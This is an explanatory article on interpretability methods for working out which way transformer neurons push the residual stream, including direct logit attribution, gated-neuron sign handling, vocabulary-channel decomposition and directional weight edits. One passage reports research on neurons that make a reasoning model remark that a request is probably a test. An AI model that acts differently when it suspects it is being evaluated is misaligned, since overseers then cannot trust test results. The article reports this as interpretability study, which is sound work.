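# How to Tell Which Way a Neuron Pushes the Residual Stream of a Transformer, and with What Effect

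## What does it mean for a neuron to push the residual stream in a direction?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to explain those probabilities by the model's internal parts, and neurons are among the smallest parts they study. Each neuron adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Finding out which way a neuron pushes the stream means finding out which outputs or internal features its vector strengthens and which it weakens.

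Knowing which way neurons push helps people edit a model's behavior. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, increased the weight of only ten neurons' vectors in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its generated text by almost half. Choosing neurons for an edit like this requires knowing both the direction in which each one pushes and whether the push affects the output, because a neuron can add a large vector in a clear direction and still change the output very little.

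### From text to token scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the model learned in training, and the model looks up one embedding for each position in the text. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

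The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a series of additions. Each layer has two blocks. The first holds several attention heads. Each head weights the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a transformed mixture of them to the vector at the current position. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. The second block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Both blocks add to the vector they receive rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this accumulating vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding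 and the outputs of all the layers so far.

After the last layer the model normalises the final vector, which mainly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then compares the result with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors make up the unembedding matrix, and the vector that belongs to a token is that token's unembedding direction. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total of all the exponentials. Since every token shares the same total, the relative probability of two tokens A and B depends only on the difference between their logits:

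P(A) / P(B) = exp(logit of A − logit of B)

If token A's logit is 1 higher than token B's, A is about 2.7 times as probable as B, whatever the other logits are. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so researchers often study the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

The comparison that produces a logit is a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For (3,4,0) and (1,0,0) this gives 3×1 + 4×0 + 0×0 = 3. The dot product is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles. It also scales with the length of either vector, so researchers use the cosine when only the angle matters. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The two vectors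 above have lengths 5 and 1, so their cosine is 0.6. Making the first vector ten times as long, (30,40,0), raises the dot product to 30 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

A neuron pushes the residual stream in a given direction if the vector it adds has a positive dot product with that direction, and in the opposite direction if the dot product is negative.

The definition needs a reference direction because the stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. For most models, it is therefore not informative to say only that a neuron raises coordinate 412, but it is informative to say that the neuron pushes towards the unembedding direction of *Paris*, since that direction would rotate along with everything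 else.

Neurons differ from stream coordinates in this respect. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so a rotation that mixed the neurons would change the result. This makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own and better suited to study one at a time, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, but it doesn't guarantee that they have such a meaning.

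### The output of an MLP layer as a sum of writes

An ordinary MLP layer uses two matrices. The first takes the normalised residual stream and produces one number for each neuron. The layer applies its nonlinear function to that number, and the result is the neuron's activation, which differs from one token position to the next. The second matrix holds one output vector for each neuron. Training determines these output vectors, and they stay the same for every input thereafter. With activations a₁, a₂, … and output vectors w₁, w₂, …, the layer computes

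MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each term in this sum is one neuron's write, which is the neuron's activation times its output vector. The length of the write depends on the activation, and is zero when the activation is zero, but the write always lies along the line through that output vector.

This reading of the MLP owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. The model they studied had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 entries in total. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical input, so the layer's output usually combined hundreds of writes. In at least about 68% of cases,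 the token that the layer's whole output ranked highest was not the top token of any single output vector in the layer. In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues called each neuron's write a sub-update and explicitly split it into a static output vector and a coefficient that depends on the input.

Some models also add a bias, a constant vector that belongs to no neuron; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states the sum with this extra term. Attention heads fit the same scheme. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual formula for an attention block, which joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, is equivalent to letting each head add its own vector to the stream. The whole final stream is then a plain sum:

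final residual stream = embedding + writes of all heads + writes of all neurons + biases

If we record every activation during a run and add up all the terms, the total equals the final stream, apart from rounding. Recent work still starts from this identity. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats both heads and single neurons as units that each add a vector to one shared space. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) names this additive structure as the property that makes it possible to attribute an output to components.

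The identity has two limits. The first is that the sum describes one finished run exactly but does not show what would have happened without a given neuron, because each neuron's activation depends nonlinearly on everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues note that this nonlinearity also prevents us from expanding an MLP layer into separate linear paths.

The other limit is that neurons' output vectors overlap. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions about a hundred to one. The output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. As a result, many neurons push along almost any given direction at once, some one way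 and some the other.

### Why the sign of the activation matters

The model in the 2020 paper used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces every negative number with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore either adds a positive multiple of its output vector to the residual stream or adds nothing, so you can tell which way an active neuron pushes from its output vector alone.

GELU and Swish (also known as SiLU) are newer, smooth versions of ReLU that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. GELU never falls below about −0.17, and Swish never falls below about −0.28. A neuron with one of these functions can therefore subtract a small multiple of its output vector, but its large activations are all positive.

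Gated neurons can do far more. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP layers in which two numbers determine each activation. The neuron has two sets of input weights in place of one. The layer passes the first number, the gate input, through a function such as Swish, which gives the gate value, and then multiplies this by the second number, the linear input, which goes through no function at all:

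activation of a SwiGLU neuron = Swish(gate input) × linear input

GeGLU is the same as SwiGLU, but with GELU in place of Swish. Shazeer compared the designs at equal parameter count on filling in missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but the gains were enough for the field to adopt the design, and gated neurons are the normal case in recent open models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

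The linear input can be positive or negative, and so can the activation. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. If the gate input is 3, the gate value is about 2.86. A linear input of 2 then gives an activation of about 5.7, and a linear input of −2 gives about −5.7, so the two writes have equal length and point in opposite directions. A slightly negative gate input produces a smaller activation with the opposite sign to the linear input. For example, a gate input of −1 gives a gate value of about −0.27, so a linear input of −2 yields an activation of about +0.54.

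Gerstner and Schütze observe that reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input weights and its output vector leaves its behavior unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The sign of the stored output vector is therefore arbitrary. A gated neuron's weights determine the line along which it writes, but learning which way it pushes along that line requires its activation on actual text. ReLU neurons do not have this problem, and methods from the period when they were standard do not always account for it.

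Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested how much the shallow negative values matter in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, all of which use SwiGLU. They chose the neurons whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve and set those inputs to zero wherever they were negative. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral on ordinary text; it took 5% to double Qwen's. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons did much less damage. Altering only 1% of neurons also made the models markedly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

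The experiment makes it hard to defend looking only at a neuron's large positive activations. It does not show how often gated neurons subtract their output vectors, because it concerns the sign of the gate input. When the gate input is negative, the activation can still be positive or negative, depending on the linear input.

### Three questions about one neuron

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its output vector gives its write, the vector it adds to the residual stream. This does not tell us how the write directly affects the output, or how the output would change if the neuron were missing. These two questions sound similar, and people often conflate them when they talk informally about "the effect of a neuron".

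*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal inference to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component's value changes and every other component keeps its value from the original run. In a transformer, the component's write travels down the residual stream unaltered and reaches the unembedding as one term of the final sum, so the direct effect is the difference that term makes there. The total effect is the change in the output when the component's value changes and the rest of the model then runs on, so that every later head and neuron can respond to the changed stream. Researchers usually measure the total effect by ablation, replacing an activation with zero or some other value.

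A neuron's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. A neuron in an early layer may write a vector orthogonal to every unembedding direction of interest, and so have no direct effect on those tokens, while a later neuron's activation depends on that vector. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so a neuron's write at an earlier token can affect the prediction at the last token only indirectly, and that influence counts only towards the total effect. A write with a large direct effect may also have a small total effect because later components compensate when it is removed.

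McGrath and colleagues saw the first pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. In the very last layers, only the direct effect was sizable, as expected, since few components remain to respond. These results are for whole attention and MLP layers, and single neurons could behave less regularly.

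Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. The direct effect is the right one for decomposing the output of a given run, but someone who plans to remove or edit a neuron needs the total effect.

### An example with three neurons

A very small model lets us compare the methods on the same numbers. Its residual stream has three dimensions, and we look only at the last MLP layer, which has three neurons. Everything outside this layer, including the embedding, contributes a total of (1,0,0) to the residual stream. The output is one of two tokens, A or B, whose unembedding directions are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) respectively. We align these directions with the first two coordinates for convenience, though they would not be aligned in a real model.

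| Source | Activation | Output vector | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | – | – | (1,0,0) |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | (1,0,0) | (2,0,0) |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | (0,0,10) | (0,0,5) |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | (1,−1,0) | (−1,1,0) |
| Final residual stream | | | (2,1,5) |

The last row is the sum of the four writes above it. Neuron 2 makes the longest write even though its activation is closest to zero, because its output vector is ten units long. Neuron 3 must be gated, since an activation of −1 is well below anything ReLU, GELU or Swish can produce without a gate. A gate value of 1 and a linear input of −1 would produce this activation. Neuron 3's write points opposite to its output vector, so anyone who looked only at the weights would get the direction backwards.

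None of this can be worked out from the final stream alone, because countless other sets of writes also add up to (2,1,5). Recovering the right-hand column requires both the weights and the activations from the run. The three neurons are in the last layer for simplicity, so their writes can't affect any later head or neuron and pass through only the final normalisation and the unembedding before reaching the logits of A and B.

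## Which tokens does a neuron promote or suppress?

The final residual stream in the three-neuron example is (2,1,5). If we ignore normalisation for now, its dot products with the unembedding directions of A and B are 2 and 1, so A's logit is 1 higher than B's. The stream is a sum of writes, so we can take the same dot products with each write to find how much each neuron contributed to A's lead. This method, called projection onto unembedding directions, gives a neuron's direct effect on each token's logit.

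### From the logit lens to a score for each neuron

The method grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in August 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. A model normally compares the residual stream with the unembedding directions only after the last layer. The logit lens makes the same comparison after a middle layer, by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the stream at that point. This gives the probabilities that the model would output if it stopped there. Repeating the comparison after every layer shows how a prediction develops.

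In our example, the stream is (1,0,0) before the last MLP layer and (2,1,5) after it. The logits of A and B are 1 and 0 before the layer, and 2 and 1 after it. A leads by 1 both times, which gives it a probability of about 73%, so the logit lens shows no change across the layer. But two of the layer's neurons pushed hard in opposite directions and cancelled out. To see this, we need a score for each neuron.

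Geva and colleagues worked out such a score in their 2022 paper. It has two parts. The first is the dot product of the neuron's output vector w with a token's unembedding direction u:

weight-only score for token t = uₜ · w

Multiplying the whole unembedding matrix by w gives this score for every token at once, and sorting the scores ranks the vocabulary from the tokens that w favours most to those it disfavours most. No input text is needed. The second part is the neuron's activation a on a particular input. Multiplying the two gives the neuron's direct logit attribution (DLA):

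DLA to token t = a × (uₜ · w)

To find out how a neuron affects the choice between two tokens, we subtract one DLA from the other:

DLA to A minus B = a × (u_A − u_B) · w

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used this second form to find the parts of Google's Gemma 2B that choose between verb forms such as *has* and *have*. In a real model the final normalisation rescales all these numbers, and researchers usually hold the scale fixed. The numbers for our example leave it out:

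| Source | Weight-only score, A minus B | Activation | DLA to A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | – | – | +1 |
| Neuron 1 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | | | +1 |

The last column adds up to A's actual lead. Neuron 2 writes the longest vector but contributes nothing, because that vector is at right angles to both unembedding directions. Neuron 3's output vector favours A the most, but its activation is negative, so on this input the neuron pushes towards B.

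DLA works for a neuron in any layer, but it measures only the direct effect and leaves out the responses of later heads and neurons.

### Why the score for a single token can mislead

A neuron with a positive DLA to a token usually raises that token's probability, and one with a negative DLA usually lowers it, but not always, because the probability depends on how the token's logit compares with all the others. Geva and colleagues treat the sign of the DLA as the direction in which the probability moves. So does *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024), which studies neurons in multilingual models and gives each one an "effective score", defined as its DLA to the correct answer.

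Suppose a neuron adds (2,3,0) to a stream that contains (1,0,0). The logit of A rises from 1 to 3, and the logit of B rises from 0 to 3. The neuron's DLA to A is +2, yet the probability of A falls from 73% to 50% because B's logit rose more.

The softmax formula gives the exact condition. If a write adds sₜ to the logit of each token t, and pₜ is the token's probability beforehand, then the write multiplies that probability by

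exp(sₜ) / (p₁ exp(s₁) + p₂ exp(s₂) + …)

The denominator is an average over the vocabulary, weighted by token probability. A token becomes more probable only if its own term exceeds this average. In the example, exp(2) is about 7.4 and the average is about 10.8, so A loses almost a third of its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a neuron could have the same large positive DLA to every token and no effect on the output.

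Logit differences avoid the problem, because the DLA to A minus B is exactly the change in the log odds between A and B. They require a second token to compare with, which many tasks supply, such as continuing a sentence with either *has* or *have*.

When there is no obvious rival, the usual remedy is to centre the unembedding matrix by subtracting the average unembedding direction from every token's direction. A token's score is then its old score minus the average score across the vocabulary. The model's probabilities stay the same because every logit shifts by the same amount. In our example, the average direction is (0.5,0.5,0), and the centred directions of A and B are (0.5,−0.5,0) and (−0.5,0.5,0). The write (2,3,0) now scores −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, correctly showing that it suppresses A and promotes B.

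Centred scores still don't match changes in probability exactly, because centring gives every token equal weight, and most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. A neuron that lowers the logits of thousands of implausible tokens will have positive centred scores for all the plausible ones, although it barely changes their probabilities. Centred scores are therefore useful for surveying a neuron's effects across the vocabulary, but the difference between two plausible tokens' scores is more reliable for explaining a single prediction.

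### Do a neuron's top tokens have anything in common?

Any vector, even a random one, produces a ranking of the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues therefore tested whether the tokens at the top of a neuron's ranking share a theme more often than expected by chance. They took the output vectors of ten random neurons from each layer of two models, which gave 120 vectors from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each vector, graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens and noted any pattern that covered at least four of them. They classed each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM, they also used a class for names.

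The students did the same for random vectors whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real ones:

| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Top tokens that fit a pattern, WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Outputs of whole MLP layers | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These figures leave out patterns that consisted only of punctuation and very common words. One GPT-2 neuron had *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi* among its top tokens, and another had *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *where*. The low figures for whole layers are a good reason to look at single neurons, since adding many neurons' writes together hides their individual themes.

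People found patterns in a sixth to a quarter of the random vectors' top tokens, so a few related words at the top of a list are weak evidence by themselves. Real and random vectors differed more clearly in semantic patterns. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens to a semantic pattern, compared with 4% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think their figures are underestimates because the task is difficult (each vector took 8.5 minutes on average) and some patterns require specialist knowledge to recognize.

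Geva and colleagues then asked whether neurons build a prediction by raising the right tokens or by lowering the wrong ones. They took the ten neurons with the longest writes in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 Wikipedia examples. When an MLP layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, these neurons' DLA to that token averaged 1.3. When a layer displaced the top token, their DLA to the displaced token averaged 0.1, so on average they hadn't lowered its logit. They concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promotion. In WikiLM, both averages were close to zero.

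This conclusion depends on where we set zero, and the softmax doesn't determine that, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the neurons add 2 to the score of every other candidate and 0.1 to the old leader's, the leader's probability falls just as it would if they had subtracted 1.9 from its score and left the rest alone. We can call this promotion of the others or suppression of the leader. To distinguish the two, we have to look at how a neuron's scores are distributed over the whole vocabulary.

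### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed weight-only scores over all tokens for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. They found three common shapes among the neurons' score distributions.

- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a small, related set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
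- **Suppression neurons** lower a small, related set in the same way. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition neurons** divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

These neurons can be found automatically using three statistics of the scores. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme scores, and is 3 for a normal distribution. All three depend only on deviations from the average, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

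Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a neuron scores +1 on 50 of them and 0 on the rest. The kurtosis of its scores is about 998 and the skew is about +32. If it scores −1 on those 50 tokens instead, the kurtosis is the same but the skew is about −32. A neuron that scores +1 on half of the vocabulary and −1 on the other half has a kurtosis of only 1 and no skew, so only its variance makes it stand out. Real neurons are much noisier, and Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis above 10 as their cutoff when they compared skews in the last four layers.

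Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards, then the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies and largely the same in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the earlier conclusion to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress tokens.

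They also noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for instance, is most active just before a year. Their explanation is that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than one neuron could. Inferring a neuron's direction from the text that activates it can therefore give the wrong answer. Someone who saw this neuron activate before *1970* would conclude that it promotes years, when it actually suppresses them.

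### Reading the scores of gated neurons

In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use GELU without a gate, the sign of the skew shows whether a strongly active neuron promotes or suppresses tokens. The sign doesn't show this for gated neurons, because the stored sign of their output vectors is arbitrary, and reversing a vector flips the skew without changing the variance or kurtosis. A gated neuron whose skew suggests suppression will promote the same tokens whenever its activation is negative.

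Ferrando and Costa-jussà found an example in Gemma 2B. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and traced how it chose the matching verb. An attention head in layer 13 writes a signal for the subject's number. Later neurons respond to it, including neuron 1138 in layer 17, which is active only when the subject is plural. The head's signal then pushes the neuron's gate input up and its linear input down, so the activation is negative. If we account for this sign, the neuron's top tokens are plural verb forms in languages other than English, such as the Italian *sembrano* and the Spanish *continúan*. If we ignored the sign, these words would be at the bottom of the ranking, and we would conclude that the neuron suppresses plural verbs.

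Neuron 2069 in layer 13 has a positive activation for plural subjects, when it promotes *are* and *were*, and a negative activation for singular subjects, when it promotes *is*, *has* and *was*. Describing it therefore takes two lists, one for each sign. Even the list for negative activations is mixed, because the plural verbs *sembrano* and *continúan* appear there next to *is* and *has*. To learn how this neuron affects the choice between *has* and *have*, it is better to compute its DLA to the difference between their logits than to interpret the list.

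Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) corrected for the sign slightly differently in a much larger model, the open model QwQ-32B. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, they looked for neurons that lead a reasoning model to remark, as such models sometimes do in their written reasoning, that a request is probably a test. They subtracted each neuron's average activation in the rest of the reasoning from its average in sentences with such a remark, then divided by the pooled standard deviation to get Cohen's d. If d was negative, they reversed the neuron's output vector before projecting it onto the vocabulary.

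They did this for 20 neurons with extreme values of d. For nine of them, at least five of the top ten tokens were related to testing, such as *test*, *testing* and the Chinese equivalents, and for three of these nine, all ten were. Other neurons promoted different themes, including one with *refuse*, *avoid* and *safeguard*, and about five had no clear theme. The neurons with negative d showed the same pattern once reversed, so their stored vectors suppress test-related tokens when the activation is positive. Because all 20 neurons were chosen for their extreme d, the result doesn't show how readable a typical neuron is.

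The sign of d can also differ from the sign of the activation. Suppose a neuron's output vector suppresses *test*, and its activation averages 3 in ordinary reasoning and 1 in remarks about testing. Its d is negative, so the procedure reverses the vector and *test* appears among the promoted tokens. But the neuron suppresses *test* in both contexts, only less in the remarks. The reversed vector describes how the neuron's write changes from ordinary reasoning to the remarks, not which way the neuron pushes in either context.

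### Splitting an output vector into several themes

Correcting the sign doesn't help if a neuron mixes several themes, since its top tokens may then come from all of them or from none we can recognise. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tried to separate the themes using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, builds on kurtosis. They first checked that high kurtosis is a sign of a single clear theme, using neurons that earlier research had linked to one concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

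ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and rotates it step by step to raise the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The resulting direction is called a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores in that channel, so that the next search finds a different channel, and repeats this 50 times. For example, an output vector might yield one channel of tokens about riding and another of tokens about parents.

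Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.1 8B. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

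They also tried plain projection on 20 of the Gemma neurons, taking the top 50 tokens as the first theme, the next 50 as the second, and so on. Only 10% of these themes passed, compared with 46% to 47% for ROTATE in the same layers. In another test, a language model had to pick which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron was active. It picked correctly 55% to 60% of the time with ROTATE's descriptions and 4% of the time with those from plain projection. Guessing would give 20%.

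Plain projection did much worse in both tests, but they used the neurons' gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active, rather than their output vectors. To study output vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues fed the vector into the start of the model in place of a token, with a prompt that led the model to put the vector's content into words. Removing one channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it slightly on average. This is good evidence that the output vector contains the channels and that the model can use them. It is weaker evidence about the neuron's normal effect, because the researchers had to scale the vector up several hundred times and put it where the neuron never writes.

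Plain projection is still the correct way to calculate a neuron's direct effect on the logits. An active neuron writes its whole output vector, so the unembedding receives the sum of all its channels. The channels' top tokens may gain little from that sum. Among the 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of these tokens were outside the top 200 in plain projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle of the vocabulary. If output vectors resemble gate vectors in this respect, a neuron can contain a clear channel for a word and still add almost nothing to that word's logit. In that case, the channels are more useful for describing what later layers might read from the neuron's output.

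The method also works for gated neurons. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has a positive activation in technical text about negation and minus signs, where its channels promote words such as *negative* and *positive*. Its activation is negative in phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where the same output vector promotes *wasn't*, *until* and *wait*.

### Why many token lists are unreadable

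Most neurons don't have a clear list of related tokens, and one of the main reasons is their depth in the model. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of output vectors through the training of OLMo 2 7B. It started near zero (they subtract 3, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero), rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in the middle and final layers.

Early neurons mostly do something other than promote or suppress next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium that each activate for one particular word, and others in the first three layers that respond to a token's position in the text. Such neurons supply information to later layers and need not write along the unembedding direction of any likely next token, so their token lists don't show what the write is for. A later layer may also erase the write before it reaches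 the output.

The unembedding directions may also be a poor guide to the residual stream in early layers, since training fits them to the stream after the last layer. The problem is less severe in models like Gemma, which use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. Avrahamy and colleagues gave this as their reason for testing an early layer in Gemma, and chose middle-to-late layers in Llama. Some researchers instead fit a separate lens to each earlier layer.

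Late neurons can be unreadable too. The top 30 tokens of a partition neuron are an arbitrary sample of the thousands it raises, and only comparing whole classes of tokens reveals the division. Entropy neurons, which change how confident the model is, write almost at right angles to all the unembedding directions. Their lists look as definite as any other because shrinking all the scores doesn't change their order, so it helps to check the scores as well as the ranking. The vocabulary also adds noise, because many tokens are fragments of words and some "glitch tokens", which the model rarely met in training, have abnormally long or short vectors. A very long vector gives a large dot product with almost anything, and Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known glitch tokens because their search kept converging on these tokens.

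A neuron may therefore still have an effect when its list of tokens is unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium whose output makes an attention head in layer 5 attend more to the first token of the text. The head then adds a shorter vector to the residual stream, so the neuron in effect switches the head off. The neuron does this by writing in a direction that the head responds to but that doesn't correspond to any token.

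## How is a push along a direction that is not a token measured?

A neuron can write in a direction that affects later layers but matches no token, as the GPT-2 neuron that switches off an attention head does. Such directions appear to be common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures how closely each output vector in a GELU language model matches any single token, using the vector's highest cosine with a centred unembedding direction. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the median output vector matched its best token no more closely than a random vector would. In the last third, the median cosine was only 0.006 above the chance level of 0.143.

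Researchers find which way such a neuron pushes by replacing the unembedding direction with a vector that represents a concept or a behavior.

### Finding a direction and scoring neurons on it

The simplest way to get a direction is to run the model on texts that involve the concept and on similar texts that don't, and record the residual stream at the same layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference of means, and dividing this by its length gives a unit direction:

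d = (average with the concept − average without it) / length of the difference

The other common way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that uses the dot product of the stream and a weight vector to predict whether the concept is present. The trained weight vector serves as the direction.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used both methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The model received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, and it answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict these cases from the stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Because the stream has 8,192 dimensions, a probe can fit 100 examples perfectly even if the stream doesn't predict the behavior. Jalal-Kamali therefore tested the probe on prompts left out of its training and compared it with probes trained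 on shuffled labels. At the best layer, the probe's balanced accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Directions that classify equally well can differ. Jalal-Kamali fitted a difference-of-means direction to each half of the prompts, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.82. Another fitting method separated unseen prompts about as well, but its two directions had a cosine of only 0.29. A neuron could score highly on one such direction and near zero on another, so a direction's stability is worth checking before it is used to rank neurons.

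The score itself is DLA with the new direction in place of the unembedding direction:

score on d = a × (d · w)

Suppose that in our three-neuron example the direction (0,0.6,0.8) stands for legal language:

| Source | DLA to A minus B | Score on "legal" |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | +1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Neuron 3 | −2 | +0.6 |

Neuron 2 has no direct effect on the choice between A and B, but it pushes the stream towards "legal" more than any other neuron does.

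### Using the scores to edit a model

In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used these scores to choose which weights to edit in reasoning models. These models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often fail when a maths problem includes an irrelevant condition. For each of five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers collected 20 problems that the model solved in their original form but got wrong when an irrelevant condition was added.

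They extracted two directions at each layer. For the token-level direction, they fed the model the same written solution after both versions of a problem, found the positions where its next-token predictions differed most, and measured how the stream changed there. For the sequence-level direction, they let the model write its own solution to each version and compared the stream's averages over the whole solutions. They also divided each coordinate's average change by a measure of how much that change varied between problems, to favour coordinates that changed consistently. Unlike a plain difference of means, the result depends on the stream's arbitrary coordinates, because a rotation would alter which coordinates look consistent.

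Fu and colleagues then calculated a × (d · w) for every neuron, averaged it over the tokens of each solution and over solutions, and ranked the neurons with positive averages. They took the top 25% on the token-level direction and removed the part of each output vector that lies along it:

new w = w − (d · w) d

After this edit, the neuron's score on d is zero for every input, and the part of its write at right angles to d stays the same. They edited attention heads in the same way, using the sequence-level direction and every head with a positive score. Averaged over the five models and five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy changed as follows:

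| Model | Original problems | With an irrelevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| Neurons edited | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Neurons and heads edited | 67.2% | 65.5% |

Editing the neurons alone produced most of the improvement on the altered problems. It also made the models devote less of their reasoning to the irrelevant condition, as intended. A language model compared 500 pairs of solutions from before and after the edit. It judged that the share of reasoning devoted to the condition fell in 51.6% of pairs and rose in 4.4%. In the remaining pairs, its verdict mostly depended on the order of the solutions. The share of solutions that repeated the condition's wording fell by 77.5%.

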